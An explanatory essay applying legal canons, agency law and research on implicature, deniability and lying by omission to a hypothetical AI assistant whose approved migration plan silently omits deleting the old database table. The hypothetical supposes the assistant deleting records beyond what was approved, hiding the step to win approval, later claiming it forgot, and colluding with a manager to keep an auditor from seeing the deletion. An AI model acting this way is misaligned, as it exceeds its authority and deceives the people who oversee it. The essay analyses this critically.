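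Finally, the argument had no stopping point. If naming threats to others in the workplace excluded every other threat, an employer couldn't turn away someone who endangered people outside it. Souter asked whether a meat packer would have had no defense for refusing to hire Typhoid Mary, the cook who infected people with typhoid. The same problem arises with the logins in the database plan.

The inference about the old table survives all three objections. The assistant wrote nothing like "may include". Copying and deleting do go together, since they make up moving, so leaving one out of the plan looks deliberate. And a manager can reason from that pairing without having to conclude that nobody will log in. But checking a copy and sending records to another company don't usually go together, so on Souter's reasoning the absence of the outside checking service from the plan means little.

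### When courts do treat a list as complete

The Supreme Court drew the inference in *Esteras v. United States* (2025), citing *Echazabal*. The case concerned what judges may consider when deciding whether to revoke supervised release, the period of monitoring that can follow a federal prison sentence. According to Criminal Legal News' *SCOTUS Announces Courts May Not Consider § 3553(a)(2)(A)*, Congress had set out ten factors for sentencing, and the supervised-release law lists eight of them. The two it omits include retribution. SCOTUSblog reports that the Court held, by seven votes to two, that judges may not consider retribution, because listing most of the factors and omitting that one "raises a strong inference" that they may not.

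Here the established series was in the statute book, so anyone could compare the two lists. A manager reading an assistant's plan rarely has such a list to compare it with. But if the company has a standard ten-step procedure for migrations and the plan contains eight of the steps, the manager has good reason to think the assistant left out the other two deliberately.

Courts don't always take "may include" to leave a list open. Kentucky's constitution lets the legislature decide how the state appoints minor officers, in a manner that "may include a requirement of consent by the Senate". In *Fox v. Grayson* (2010), which Chen discusses, the Kentucky Supreme Court concluded that the legislature could not also require the consent of the House of Representatives. The judges reasoned that only three arrangements were possible (Senate, House or both), so naming one strongly suggested that the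 others were excluded.

Chen doubts that this logic is persuasive without the history behind it. Kentucky's House had never had such a power, and the ballot question mentioned only the Senate's consent. If Chen is right, the Kentucky judges, like the manager, were relying on what they already knew about how such things usually go.

### Dogs, cats and a rabbit

Tobia and colleagues tested whether ordinary people read lists as these canons predict. They recruited 4,500 people in the United States and analyzed the answers of the 4,430 who passed their checks. Each participant read about laws, company rules, or rules containing invented words. To test *expressio unius*, the researchers used the rule "No one may enter restaurants with dogs or cats", described Jim walking in with a pet rabbit, and asked whether the rule bans only dogs and cats or some other things too.

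When the rule came from a restaurant chain, 36% of people took the list as complete, compared with 52% when it was a law. The researchers counted only each person's first answer, so that earlier questions couldn't influence the result, which left about 70 people per figure. Neither figure differs from an even split by the strict standard the researchers used for multiple comparisons, so the safest conclusion is that people disagreed. Tobia and colleagues also gave the legal version to 122 law students, who leaned more toward the complete reading, although the article's summary table classes their result as unclear.

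The answer choices may have lowered these figures. To treat the list as complete, participants had to agree that "there is no other prohibition on entering restaurants with anything". Someone who thought the rabbit was allowed might still reject that statement, since it seems to allow any other animal too. People could also easily guess why a restaurant bans dogs and cats, and that reason applies fairly well to rabbits. When the list used invented words, so that nobody could guess a reason, people apparently leaned toward treating it as complete.

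Chen tested whether explaining the *expressio unius* canon changes how people read. About 1,500 American adults read a requirement that an animal feed label state "the ingredients from which the feed is made", and judged whether the label must also give the percentage of each ingredient. For half of them the requirement came from a law, and for the other half it came from a manufacturer instructing a graphic designer. Before judging, some read a plain explanation of the canon, which used the park sign as an example and warned that the inference doesn't always hold. Others were told only to give the words their everyday meaning, and the rest got no guidance.

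Compared with no guidance, the explanation lowered the share who read the unlisted duty into the text by 9 percentage points for the law and 12 for the private instruction. Compared with the reminder about everyday meaning, it lowered the share by 15 points for the private instruction but made no reliable difference for the law. After reading the explanation, about 56% still thought the law required percentages.

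Chen concludes that canons work best as suggestions that bring to mind a reading people might have missed and prompt them to look for evidence about it. That use suits a reviewer quite well. But the explanation in this experiment pushed people toward treating the text as complete, despite the warning it included. A company that taught its managers about implied completeness in the same way might lead them to rely on the inference more.

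The people who write laws seem to accept the canon more readily than the restaurant respondents did. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff members from both parties and both chambers. Most didn't know the canon's Latin name but knew and accepted the idea. Manning (2015) cautions that the survey doesn't overcome older doubts about finding out what a legislature intended. Even if drafters generally follow the canon, they may not have thought about a particular omission.

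### Bans, duties and plans

The rabbit and the feed label are only indirect evidence about plans. A ban has to cover cases that its drafters can't foresee, so readers expect to extend it. The assistant's plan describes one migration that the assistant will carry out next, so a reader can reasonably expect the plan to mention everything important the assistant has decided to do.

Completeness also has opposite effects in bans and plans, because a complete ban lets Jim bring in his rabbit while a complete plan keeps the assistant from touching the old table. A cautious reader could therefore treat the ban as incomplete and the plan as complete, and in that case 36% would be too low an estimate for plans. Tobia and colleagues, discussing another canon, raise the possibility that people interpret prohibitions and permissions differently, and they invite others to test it.

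The feed label is closer in one respect, because the reader is deciding whether someone must do more than the text mentions. But people may have added the percentages because they thought buyers should have them, whereas a manager has no similar wish for the assistant to delete the table.

A park sign permitting pets on weekdays would be a better model than either, since a manager who approves a plan is also giving permission. But Chen used the sign to explain the canon and did not test it. The legal setting differs too, because lawyers argue over a list after something has gone wrong, while a manager reads it beforehand and can ask questions.

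### "Include" and "including but not limited to"

Under American canons, courts presume the opposite when a list follows the word "include", treating the list as incomplete. If a law provides that "motor vehicle" shall include cars, trucks, wagons and motorcycles, a court should presume that other things may count too. Souter's point about "may include" rests on a similar idea.

Ordinary readers don't reliably share the lawyers' convention that "includes" leaves a list open. Tobia and colleagues gave people almost that definition, and those who read it as part of a law leaned toward treating the list as complete. Answers to the company version were close to evenly split, and law students were divided. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that about 46% of people left the list open across the legal and company versions. An assistant that writes "The migration includes the following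 steps" to warn a manager that there may be others is relying on a convention that many readers don't follow.

Lawyers often write "including but not limited to" instead of "including". The longer phrase is meant to cancel the *expressio unius* inference that unlisted items are excluded, much as speakers can take back an implicature. *Reading Law* (2012), by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, treats the phrase as adding nothing to "including", but acknowledges that courts have not always read "including" as introducing an open list. Lawyers keep the extra words because they take a second to type, are usually copied from the last contract anyway, and could conceivably lose a case if left out.

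A catch-all phrase doesn't make a list as open as it looks. Under the canon of *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), courts read general words that accompany a list of specific things as covering only similar things. In 1931 the Supreme Court had to decide whether a law against transporting stolen vehicles applied to an airplane. The law named automobiles, trucks, wagons and motorcycles before "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that it did not cover aircraft.

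Tobia and colleagues quote Sunstein's argument for the canon, that truly general words would make the specific examples redundant. Judges can apply the same reasoning to "including but not limited to". In 2002 a federal appeals court considered a supplier's claim on a customer's goods as security for a debt. The contract described those goods as all inventory, "including but not limited to" farm chemicals and fertilizers sold by that supplier. The court limited the claim to the supplier's own products, because it made little sense to describe some of the inventory in such detail if the claim covered all of it.

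This reasoning assumes that drafters avoid redundancy, but they often don't. Gluck and Bressman (2013) report that congressional drafters knew the rule against reading words as redundant but rejected it, because they sometimes repeat themselves to satisfy political interests.

People seem to share the intuition behind *ejusdem generis*. Of those asked about a law on "gin, bourbon, vodka, rum, and other beverages", 70% thought it covered only alcoholic drinks, and 62% thought so for a company rule. The difficulty is deciding what the listed items have in common. Chen asked whether a tax on "trays, glasses, dishes, or other tableware" applied to paper napkins. Participants who read an explanation of the canon were 12 points more likely to include the napkins than those told to use everyday meaning. Chen notes that this result arguably runs against the canon, since the listed items are reusable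 and paper napkins are not, but that napkins also resemble those items in some ways.

Suppose the assistant had written "I'll do whatever the migration needs, including but not limited to these four steps". The manager could no longer take the list as complete. By *ejusdem generis*, though, the unlisted work should be of the same kind as the listed work. A backup fits whether that kind is "steps that leave the original records intact" or "steps in moving a table", but the deletion fits only the second. The manager therefore couldn't tell from the phrase whether to expect the deletion.

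Drafting authorities mostly advise against relying on implied completeness. A common rule in legislative drafting is to use "means" for a complete definition and "includes" for an open one. Kenneth Adams, who writes about contract language, recommends listing after "including" only the items that a reader might otherwise think the general word doesn't cover. For the migration, the assistant would write "I'll clean up afterwards, including deleting the old table", because the manager might not expect cleaning up to cover the deletion.

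### Does approving four steps authorize a fifth?

Canons help to settle what a list means, but agency law, the rules for people who act on others' behalf, determines whether the assistant was *entitled* to delete the table. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the most widely used American summary of these rules. Agency arises when two persons, the principal and the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. This definition applies directly to a human assistant, but only by analogy to an AI system, which is not a legal person.

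An agent has actual authority if, when acting, they reasonably believe that the principal wants them to take that action. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* notes that students tend to miss two of these conditions, that the belief must be reasonable and that it must rest on something the principal said or did. An assistant that deletes old tables because its previous employers liked tidy servers fails the second condition.

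Section 2.02 of the Restatement extends authority beyond explicit instructions to "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook gives the example of someone asked to repair a car's brakes. The owner doesn't need to authorize each turn of the socket wrench, but the request doesn't authorize a research laboratory for new braking technology.

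An approved plan is therefore not a complete list of what an agent may do. Unlike *expressio unius*, agency law starts from the assumption that people leave out the routine parts. The four unlisted steps come out like this:

| Unlisted step | Necessary? | Incidental? | Did approval cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Logins | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Ten minutes offline | Yes, if step 3 can't avoid a restart | Yes, at a time the manager wouldn't mind | Probably, unless the assistant had reason to think the timing mattered |
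| (c) Outside checking service | No, the assistant could compare the tables itself | Only if the company already sends records there | Probably not |
| (d) Deletion | No, the new database works without it | Arguable, because the company asked for a "move" | Probably not |

The assistant's best argument for (d) is again that the company asked it to "move" the records. On this view, its authority came from that request, and the manager's approval only added detail.

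But the manager's approval is also something the principal said, and it came later. The manager approved a plan to "copy" the records, with no line about removing them. Section 2.02 also requires an agent who knows what the principal means by an instruction to follow that meaning. An assistant that realizes the manager expects to keep the old table can't rely on a dictionary definition of "move".

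If the assistant doesn't know what the manager expects, the test is how a reasonable person in its position would understand the manager. That person would notice that "move" suggests removing the old table while "copy" suggests keeping it, that a deletion may be impossible to undo, and that one message to the manager would settle which was meant. The case for deletion would be stronger if the company always removed old tables on the day of a migration and the assistant knew it.

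The test applies when the agent decides how to act, not only when the principal approves the plan. If the new database rejects customer records with badly formatted dates, the assistant has to consider then whether the manager would want it to edit them. Reformatting "3/4/26" might count as incidental to copying the records, but guessing whether the customer meant March or April probably wouldn't.

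## Withdrawing or denying the implied completeness

The assistant never stated that its four steps were the whole job, so it can withdraw that implication without contradicting itself. It can do so in the plan, or it can wait until the manager finds the old table gone and then say, "I never said that was all." The wording may be nearly the same in both cases, but in the second the manager has already approved the plan.

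### Grice's test

Grice held that speakers can cancel any conversational implicature. They can do it explicitly, by adding "but not p" or "I do not mean to imply that p", where p is the thing implied. Context can also cancel an implicature, in situations where the same words would not convey p.

The database plan's implied completeness can be withdrawn either explicitly or by context. "Those are the four steps, and I'll also delete the old table" is consistent. If the assistant had written "I will do only these four things", the same addition would contradict it. If the manager and the assistant had agreed that morning to drop the old table, the four lines would no longer suggest that it was staying.

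Blome-Tillmann (2008), in *Conversational implicature and the cancellability test*, points out that Grice's test can show that something is not an implicature. Passing it doesn't prove that something is one, so the fact that the plan's implied completeness passes doesn't settle the dispute over the silent "only".

### Three disclaimers

Suppose the assistant adds the line "Other steps may be needed". The manager can no longer take the list as final. But "may" suggests steps the assistant can't yet foresee, and "needed" suggests steps the migration requires. The manager is therefore more likely to expect a restart, or repairs to badly formatted dates, than a deletion that the assistant had already decided on and that the new database doesn't require.

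"This lists only the main steps" works like the heading "Key steps". It can explain the missing logins, but it hardly affects what the manager believes about the old table.

"This list does not cover deletions" completely removes the inference about the table and makes a manager who had never considered deletion think of it. But it does not address the outside checking service, and it may even make the manager surer that the records will stay in the company, because naming one gap seems to suggest that there are no others.

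A rough calculation shows how much each line removes. The manager starts by giving a deletion a 20% chance, and the middle column gives the probability that an assistant that intends a deletion lists it.

| Line added to the plan | Chance that an intended deletion would be listed | Manager's belief in a deletion when none is listed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1% |
| "This lists only the main steps" | 90% | 2% |
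| "Other steps may be needed" | 75% | 6% |
| "This list does not cover deletions" | 0% | 20% |

The first three probabilities are guesses, but the last follows from the line itself. If the assistant leaves all deletions off the list, a missing deletion is not evidence that it won't happen, so the manager's estimate returns to 20%. Cancelling an implicature removes a reason to believe something but gives no reason to believe the opposite.

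The line "This list does not cover deletions" can itself be evidence that the assistant plans a deletion. If assistants that intend a deletion write it three times as often as those that don't, a manager who reads it should raise their estimate from 20% to 43%. If the company's template prints the line on every plan, the estimate should stay at 20%.

### Disclaimers that don't cancel

In 2006 the philosopher Matthew Weiner argued that speakers cannot always cancel an implicature explicitly. In his example, Alice is sprawled across two seats on a crowded train while Sarah stands. Sarah says she is curious whether it would be physically possible for Alice to make room for someone else, then adds that she doesn't mean Alice should make room, she's just curious. This has the form of a cancellation, but Sarah is still telling Alice to move, and more rudely than before. Adding "I mean it" would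 only sound like more sarcasm. Weiner concluded that testing whether an implicature can be cancelled doesn't help to determine when one is present.

Blome-Tillmann accepts the example but not the conclusion. Suppose Alice is on a spaceship, and an enemy's tractor beam has thrown her across the command chairs. Someone must sit there to raise the shields, and Sarah, advising by radio, says the same sentence. Here she is really asking what Alice can physically do, so the context cancels the implicature. In another case, Sarah is secretly testing a tractor beam on Alice and asks the question over an intercom. Alice takes it as a request to move, and Sarah successfully corrects her. Blome-Tillmann therefore weakens the principle to say that for every implicature, there is some context, not necessarily the original one, in which the speaker can cancel it explicitly.

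Colonna Dahlman (2013), in *Conversational Implicatures Are Still Cancellable*, defends Grice by replying that Weiner's speaker doesn't intend to cancel anything. *Infelicitous Cancellation* also defends him, arguing that a cancellation can succeed even when the result sounds wrong.

Blome-Tillmann's principle lets philosophers keep the test, but it doesn't help a reviewer much, because a disclaimer that would work in some other conversation may fail in this one. Sarah's disclaimer failed because Alice could tell she didn't mean it, whereas the warning to the students who judged why cars fail to start probably failed because it didn't bring any missing cause to mind. A clumsy disclaimer can work better. Few managers would approve a plan that said "I don't mean to suggest that the old table will survive this" without asking what that meant.

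### "I never said that was all"

Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, distinguish cancelling an implicature, which is either possible or not, from denying it, which can be more or less believable. Mary, worried that her husband is having an affair, asks her friend Susy what she thinks. Susy says she saw him at the cinema with a woman the other day, knowing that the woman was his sister. Susy could have cancelled the suggestion of an affair at the time by mentioning this. If she insists afterwards that she never meant to suggest one, Mary is unlikely to believe her.

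Mazzarella (2021), in *I didn't mean to suggest anything like that!*, explains what makes denials of an implied meaning believable. A full denial withdraws the implied meaning and offers another, as in "I only meant that…" The new meaning has to make the original remark worth the listener's attention and depend on assumptions the listener could easily have made. A professor whose recommendation letter praises only a student's English and attendance can't plausibly claim to have meant nothing more, since a hiring committee would have no use for such a letter. The implication would be easier to deny if the professor had said the same words in a casual chat with a colleague.

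Mazzarella predicts that a denial will seem less plausible when the listener asked an explicit question, or when the setting determines how much information people expect. A plan sent for approval usually meets both conditions. "I was only giving you the highlights" might be convincing if the assistant had mentioned its four steps in casual conversation, but it is a weak excuse to give a manager who had asked for a plan to approve.

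### The blanket disclaimer

A disclaimer such as "This list may not be complete" makes an assistant's later denial that it implied completeness much more plausible, because the assistant has already told readers that steps may be missing. It can quote the disclaimer to support a claim that it gave fair warning.

The manager gains very little from the line, because the assistant can truthfully attach it to any plan, whether or not that plan will end in a deletion. A manager who takes the line seriously goes back to an estimate of 20%, while one who skips over it stays at about 1%. Neither has learned whether the assistant will delete the table, so neither has a new reason to approve or reject the plan.

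Adding a line that says the plan may leave out steps takes authors little effort and may protect them, so they have good reason to put it on every plan. Reviewers who see it everywhere stop noticing it, though it may still protect the author. Much the same has happened to "including but not limited to" in contracts. A reviewer could respond by asking about every possible omission, but would then be writing the plan themselves.

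Some authors add the line because they really are unsure. They would help the manager more by saying what they are unsure about, for example "I haven't checked whether step 3 takes the application offline." The manager can then have someone check, or move the work to a Sunday.

### Why hinting pays

*The logic of indirect speech*, by Pinker, Nowak and Lee, gives the best-known account of why people leave themselves room for denial. In its example, a driver who has run a red light is deciding whether to bribe a police officer, who may be corrupt or honest. The driver can say nothing, offer money openly, or wonder aloud whether they could "take care of it here". A corrupt officer will take the hint. An honest one may understand it just as well but can't use it to prove bribery, so the driver just gets the ticket.

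Let q be the share of honest officers, and let the bribe, the ticket and an arrest cost the driver c₀, c₁ and c₂. If d is how direct the offer is, and L_h(d) and L_c(d) are the chances that an honest and a corrupt officer act on it, the driver's expected cost is

$$y=q\,[c_2L_h(d)+c_1(1-L_h(d))]+(1-q)\,[c_0L_c(d)+c_1(1-L_c(d))]$$

Suppose the bribe is $50, the ticket is $200, an arrest costs the equivalent of $5,000, and half of all officers are honest. Silence costs $200. An open offer costs 0.5 × 5,000 + 0.5 × 50 = $2,525 on average. A hint that only corrupt officers act on costs 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 50 = $125 on average.

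Hinting is the best choice here because the two kinds of officer have different thresholds. If both reacted the same way, with the chance of a reaction rising linearly with directness, hinting would never be the best choice. In that case, with these numbers, the driver should make an open offer if fewer than about 3% of officers were honest, and otherwise keep quiet. Pinker and colleagues argue that the thresholds differ, because some innocent drivers make the same remarks and an honest officer risks a false arrest.

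An assistant that expects some managers to refuse the deletion faces a similar choice. If it lists the deletion, a strict manager will refuse. If it writes "the old table will stay", every manager will approve, but anyone can later prove that this was false. If it leaves the deletion out, every manager may approve, and a strict manager who later discovers it would have to show that the omission was deliberate. Like the honest officer, that manager may hesitate to accuse the assistant without proof.

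Unlike the driver's hint, which is useless unless the corrupt officer understands it, the assistant's omission usually works best if nobody notices it.

### When both sides know

Camp studies insinuation in *Just saying, just kidding*, where a speaker uses an innocuous sentence to convey a risky message. Henry II supposedly asked whether anyone would rid him of a meddlesome priest, and after his knights killed Thomas Becket, he denied that he had meant to incite murder. According to Camp, such a denial can protect a speaker even when everyone involved knows it is false.

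She explains this by the assumptions listeners use to work out the message, which are so subtle and so tied to the occasion that a listener can rarely prove they were the right ones. A speaker who denies the message pretends to have been speaking in a slightly different context, where the words would have meant something harmless. Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, describe such denials as playing to a "virtual audience" of people who weren't there.

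Suppose the company forbids deleting customer data without a signed form. The manager knows that the assistant always clears out the old table, and would rather not deal with the form. The assistant sends its four-line plan and the manager approves it. Both know what will happen, and each knows that the other knows, but an auditor reading the plan later will find nothing about a deletion. The manager can then claim to have been misled, and the assistant can claim it forgot to list the step.

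The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker thinks listeners can never hold a speaker to an insinuation, because the speaker can always deny it. Camp disagrees, arguing that a denial works only if some other reasonable reading would make the remark a minimally cooperative contribution to the conversation. If every reasonable reading includes the risky message, the speaker is accountable for it. The standard is how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable listener to take the words, not what the speaker privately intended.

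Challenging an insinuation is awkward because the speaker can answer, "You said it, not me." Questioning a plan is easier for a manager reviewing it, since asking questions is part of the job. The manager can ask, "Will the old table still be there afterwards?" and get an answer on the record, but may not ask if they would rather not have one.

### No words to quote

When someone is accused of insinuation, listeners can repeat the sentence, recall the tone and argue about what else it could have meant. A manager who complains about the deletion can point only to the plan's four lines, all true, and the fact that they don't mention a deletion. The best evidence that this omission meant anything is outside the plan, in the manager's request and the company's usual practice. The other steps may also be evidence, if they are so detailed that leaving out a deletion looks strange.

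Someone who denies an insinuation, as Susy and the professor might, has to offer another meaning for their words. An assistant can say it forgot to list the deletion without reinterpreting anything it wrote. Mazzarella's conditions for a plausible denial therefore don't rule out this excuse, which probably makes the implication of an omission easier to deny than a hint.

But the excuse depends on facts about the author, and when the author is a computer system, someone can sometimes check them. If the assistant had already written the deletion command when it sent the plan, "I hadn't thought of it yet" is false. It could still claim that it forgot to list the step.

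### How committed people are to what they imply

Two groups of researchers have tested how harshly people judge speakers who imply something false instead of stating it. In the main experiment by Mazzarella and colleagues, participants imagined arriving to give a presentation, finding no projector, and asking two colleagues why. Adam said that Louis had removed the projector and that it was at the central office. Joe said only that Louis had given a presentation at the central office. It then turned out that the projector had been misplaced and that Louis had used a different one. Participants chose which colleague should get a demeaning assignment and which they would ask for advice about kindergartens.

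| Pair of mistaken colleagues | Would take advice from the less committed one | Would punish the more committed one |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure" or "I think, but I'm not sure" | 84% of 37 | 73% of 37 |
| Stated or implied | 73% of 41 | 63% of 41 |
| Stated or implied, repeated | 70% of 50 | 50% of 50 |

People trusted the colleague who had implied the falsehood more than the one who had stated it. The differences in punishment for these pairs were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers kept only participants who agreed that Joe meant the projector was gone, which excluded 63 of 104 in the first comparison of stating with implying. So most participants in that comparison either didn't draw the intended conclusion or weren't sure of it.

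Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Commitment and communication*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by studying broken promises. In one story, Jack needs his money back from Ben because his rent is due on Monday. Ben says he will definitely pay him back, and does so on Thursday. In a second version, Ben explicitly promises to pay before Monday. In a third, he makes the same promise, but Jack doesn't need the money until Friday. In three studies, 255, 294 and 310 participants read or watched one such story and rated whether the speaker owed an apology, whether they would rely on the speaker in future, and whether the speaker had broken a promise.

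Whether the listener had depended on the promise mattered most. None of the studies found that people were reliably more willing to depend on a speaker who had only implied the broken promise than on one who had stated it. In the second study, and in a story about fetching umbrellas in the third, people were less likely to say that a speaker had broken a promise if it was only implied. In another story, however, about watching a friend's laptop, neither the wording nor the listener's reliance changed how far people would trust the speaker later.

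The two results may be compatible, because choosing between two colleagues can reveal a slight preference that doesn't show up when each person rates a single speaker. Joe was also reporting on someone else's actions, while Ben was talking about his own. A plan is closer to Ben's case, because the assistant describes what it will do and the manager relies on it. If the promise results carry over, the manager will trust the assistant about as little as if it had written "the old table will stay", but may hesitate to call the plan a broken promise.

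In *Communication and deniability*, Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues (2023) tested denials made after the fact. Thelma asks Tommy where he was, and he says, "Sorry, I went to the laundry room." She later learns that he spent the afternoon with Sara, a new student. In some versions, Tommy then says he only meant that he was helping Sara with the washing machine. Thelma is his girlfriend in some versions, which gives him a reason to mislead her, and his sister in others.

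Among 507 participants, a reason to mislead multiplied the odds of a harsher blame rating by about 1.9, while the denial made no reliable difference. A second experiment asked 752 people what Tommy had meant by his answer. This time the denial moved people towards the harmless reading, and his motive made no difference. Even without a denial, people were more likely to choose the harmless reading after learning that Tommy hadn't been doing his laundry.

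A manager who hears "I never said that was all" might therefore doubt their own reading of the plan but still blame the assistant just as much. The manager's later account of what the plan seemed to promise is also poor evidence, since knowing about the deletion may have changed it.

None of these experiments tested an item missing from a list. Mazzarella and colleagues used only implicatures that depend on a particular context, because linguists dispute whether generalized implicatures, the kind a numbered plan seems to carry, are implicatures at all. The nearest case is another of the broken promises. Bonnie agrees to water a friend's plants without saying how often, then visits once in three weeks, although her friend had told her they need water every four or five days.

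The finding about reliance probably carries over, since the manager gave up the chance to object because of what the plan seemed to mean. It is less clear that an omission would reduce trust in an author as much as an implied promise would. The speakers in these stories were all people who had said something that pointed towards the false conclusion, and none of them could say, as the assistant can, that they had forgotten the missing item.

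## When the author is responsible for the reviewer's inference

A manager who blames the assistant for the missing table may be blaming the wrong party, because the manager inferred that the table would stay and the assistant never wrote that it would. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several tests for who is responsible for such a mistake. An author may be responsible for a reviewer's false belief because the author intended it, could have foreseen it, or shared with the reviewer a convention of treating the list as complete. Others hold reviewers responsible for conclusions the author never stated.

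### Intention

In "The Intent to Deceive" (1977), the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan distinguished eight forms of deception. In four of them the deceiver helps cause the victim's mistake (deception by commission), and in the other four the deceiver only lets it happen (deception by omission). The mistake can be gaining a false belief, keeping one, losing a true belief or failing to gain one.

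Suppose the assistant leaves out the deletion on purpose. If the manager concludes from the plan that the table will stay, the assistant has helped cause a false belief, so this is deception by commission even though every line of the plan is true. If the manager already assumed that migrations leave old tables alone, the assistant deceives by omission because it lets the manager keep a false belief. It also deceives by omission if the manager never thinks about the table and so never gains a true belief about it.

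According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, Chisholm and Feehan held that a liar violates the hearer's right to expect that speakers believe what they assert. The assistant asserted nothing about the table, so the manager needs other grounds for complaint.

Intending to mislead makes an omission worse, but an author can be responsible without it. The best argument for the intention test is that a concealing author, unlike a forgetful one, uses the manager's trust to win approval for something the manager would have refused. But an assistant might know about the deletion, have no wish to mislead anyone, and still not bother to list it. The manager would have lost the original records and would have every reason to complain.

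### Foresight

Under the foresight test, authors are responsible for false beliefs they could have predicted. Negligence law uses a similar test, as does Camp's standard for insinuation, which depends on how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable listener to take the words. The assistant could easily have predicted that a manager would count on the old table as a fallback, and one more line would have prevented the mistake.

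Being able to predict a reader's false belief isn't enough to make the author responsible for it, though. Suppose the plan does mention deleting the table, but after the third line, and the assistant knows that this manager never reads that far. The assistant can predict the false belief, but the manager is at fault for not reading. Camp handles this case by referring to a reasonable listener. However, what a reasonable manager infers from a missing line depends largely on what people in that workplace expect a plan to contain.

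### Convention

The philosophers Thomas Carson and Jennifer Saul both make warranting central to their accounts of lying. To warrant a statement is to promise or guarantee that it is true. An actor who shouts on stage that the castle is burning does not warrant that it is, and so is not lying.

Silence can also be a guarantee if people have agreed on what it means. Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lying by Omission*, describe the warrant canary. A company that may not legally reveal a secret government order announces every day that it has received none. When an order arrives, the company skips the announcement, and everyone who follows the announcements understands that it has received one. If the manager and the assistant had agreed that plans would list every deletion, a plan that listed none would likewise guarantee that nothing would be deleted. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*,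 holds that not speaking may even be lying where people can construe it as a communication.

Chernak and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to call silence a lie when the silent person had agreed to speak. Mary and Bob own a paint shop, and Mary asks Bob to tell her when the lime-green paint runs low. Bob doesn't want to buy more, so he keeps quiet when it runs low. Of the 54 people who read that Bob had agreed to tell her, 85% said he lied, compared with 41% of the 51 who read that he had refused. The researchers concede that Bob may have lied by agreeing in bad faith, rather than by keeping quiet.

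An agreement is a strong reason to hold an author responsible, but an author can be responsible without one. Suppose Bob had refused the job, then learned that the paint was toxic and watched Mary sell it. His silence would signal nothing because they had no agreement, but hardly anyone would excuse him.

Shared expectations can also excuse an author. Carson argues that two cynical negotiators who routinely misstate their limits, and know this about each other, guarantee nothing about those limits. Likewise, if a manager and an assistant both treat plans as rough sketches, the author of a plan promises very little by leaving out a step.

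### The reader's own risk

Fricker (2012), in *Stating and Insinuating*, argues that speakers take full responsibility for the truth of a message only when they state it explicitly. According to Hall and Mazzarella (2023), Anne Reboul's reason for this is that what a speaker says is closely tied to the meaning of the words, while hearers arrive at implicatures entirely by inference and so are partly responsible for them. The manager only inferred that the table would stay, and could have asked. Without some such limit, authors would have to answer for whatever their readers imagined.

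Saul's 2012 book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* contains a hard case for this view. George wants to kill Frieda, who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. She asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal, and he truthfully says no. Saul distinguishes lying from misleading by what the speaker says, but she denies that misleading is generally less wrong, and George seems to deserve little credit for his careful wording. The manager may be in an even worse position than Frieda, because Frieda knew what to ask about.

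One person's carelessness also doesn't make another less responsible. A manager who should have asked about the table was careless, but an assistant that hid the deletion is no less guilty, just as a burglar is no less guilty because the door was unlocked.

Emma Borg and Patrick Connolly distinguish two kinds of liability, which Borg (2024) explains in *What Is It to Be Responsible for What You Say?* Speakers have strict liability, which is all or nothing, for the literal content of their sentences, and conversational liability, which comes in degrees, for what they convey beyond it. If a train leaves at 10:56, someone who turned down lunch because "the train leaves at 11am" has done nothing wrong, but a rail employee who gave a traveler the same answer has.

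Borg sees both standards in a British case from 2012. Paul Chambers, annoyed that snow had closed an airport, joked on Twitter about blowing it up. Security staff had to report terrorist threats to the Ministry of Defence, but they reported the tweet only to the police. Borg takes this to show that they didn't hold Chambers to his literal words but still thought he might have meant something threatening. The High Court quashed his conviction.

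Strict liability covers only the literal content of the plan, which was true, so it does not help the manager, even though a formal approval resembles the rail inquiry more than the lunch invitation. Under strict liability, an assistant would be at fault for writing "the copy takes ten minutes" if the copy took twelve, but not for leaving out the deletion. The manager's complaint rests on conversational liability, and Borg concedes that its conditions are hard to state.

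### Lies, misleading truths and silence

Jörg Meibauer, one critic of Saul's division between lying and misleading, argues that a speaker who knowingly implicates something false can be lying. In *Are false implicatures lies?*, Weissman and Terkourafi (2018) put the question to 60 people, using 15 short dialogues. Each dialogue had three versions of the surrounding story, which made the speaker's remark true, false, or true but misleading. Participants rated each remark from 1 (definitely not a lie) to 7 (definitely a lie). The averages, excluding one dialogue that depended on irony, were 1.41 for the true remarks, 6.18 for the false ones and 3.01 for the misleading ones.

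The dialogue closest to an incomplete plan involves a ship's log. The captain has recorded that the mate was drunk, and the mate takes revenge by writing that the captain is not drunk today. This is true, but it suggests that the captain usually is drunk. Ratings were clearly above those for an honest remark and clearly below those for a lie.

Numbers were an exception. In one story, Molly has eaten all six of her roommate's cupcakes and admits, "I ate three." This is literally true, since anyone who eats six has eaten three, but participants rated the remark 6.5. An assistant that wrote "I'll make four changes" and then made five might therefore strike people as lying, even if it would not have done so by listing the same changes without the number. Only 20 people rated each version, and each type of implicature was tested with only one story.

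People didn't seem to be judging motives. Another 40 participants read the misleading stories without the dialogue and rated how likely the character was to try to lie. Their ratings did not reliably predict which remarks the first group called lies. Weissman and Terkourafi conclude that people mostly judge the literal meaning. Meibauer (2023) replies in *On commitment to untruthful implicatures* that there is growing evidence that ordinary people do count false implicatures as lies, depending on how committed the speaker is to them.

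People judge pure silence even more mildly, at least when they can choose among several descriptions. Chernak and colleagues gave 53 people the original paint story, in which Mary asks Bob to tell her and the story doesn't say how he answers, and let them tick every description that fitted. For his silence, 96% ticked "withheld information", 25% "misled" and 6% "lied". When Bob told Mary that they had plenty, 83% of another group ticked "lied". Making the paint toxic raised the share who called silence a lie from 14% to 25%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Across six other stories with 616 participants, 15% called silence a lie and 87% called a false statement a lie. The assistant's case is different because it sent a plan, while Bob sent Mary no message.

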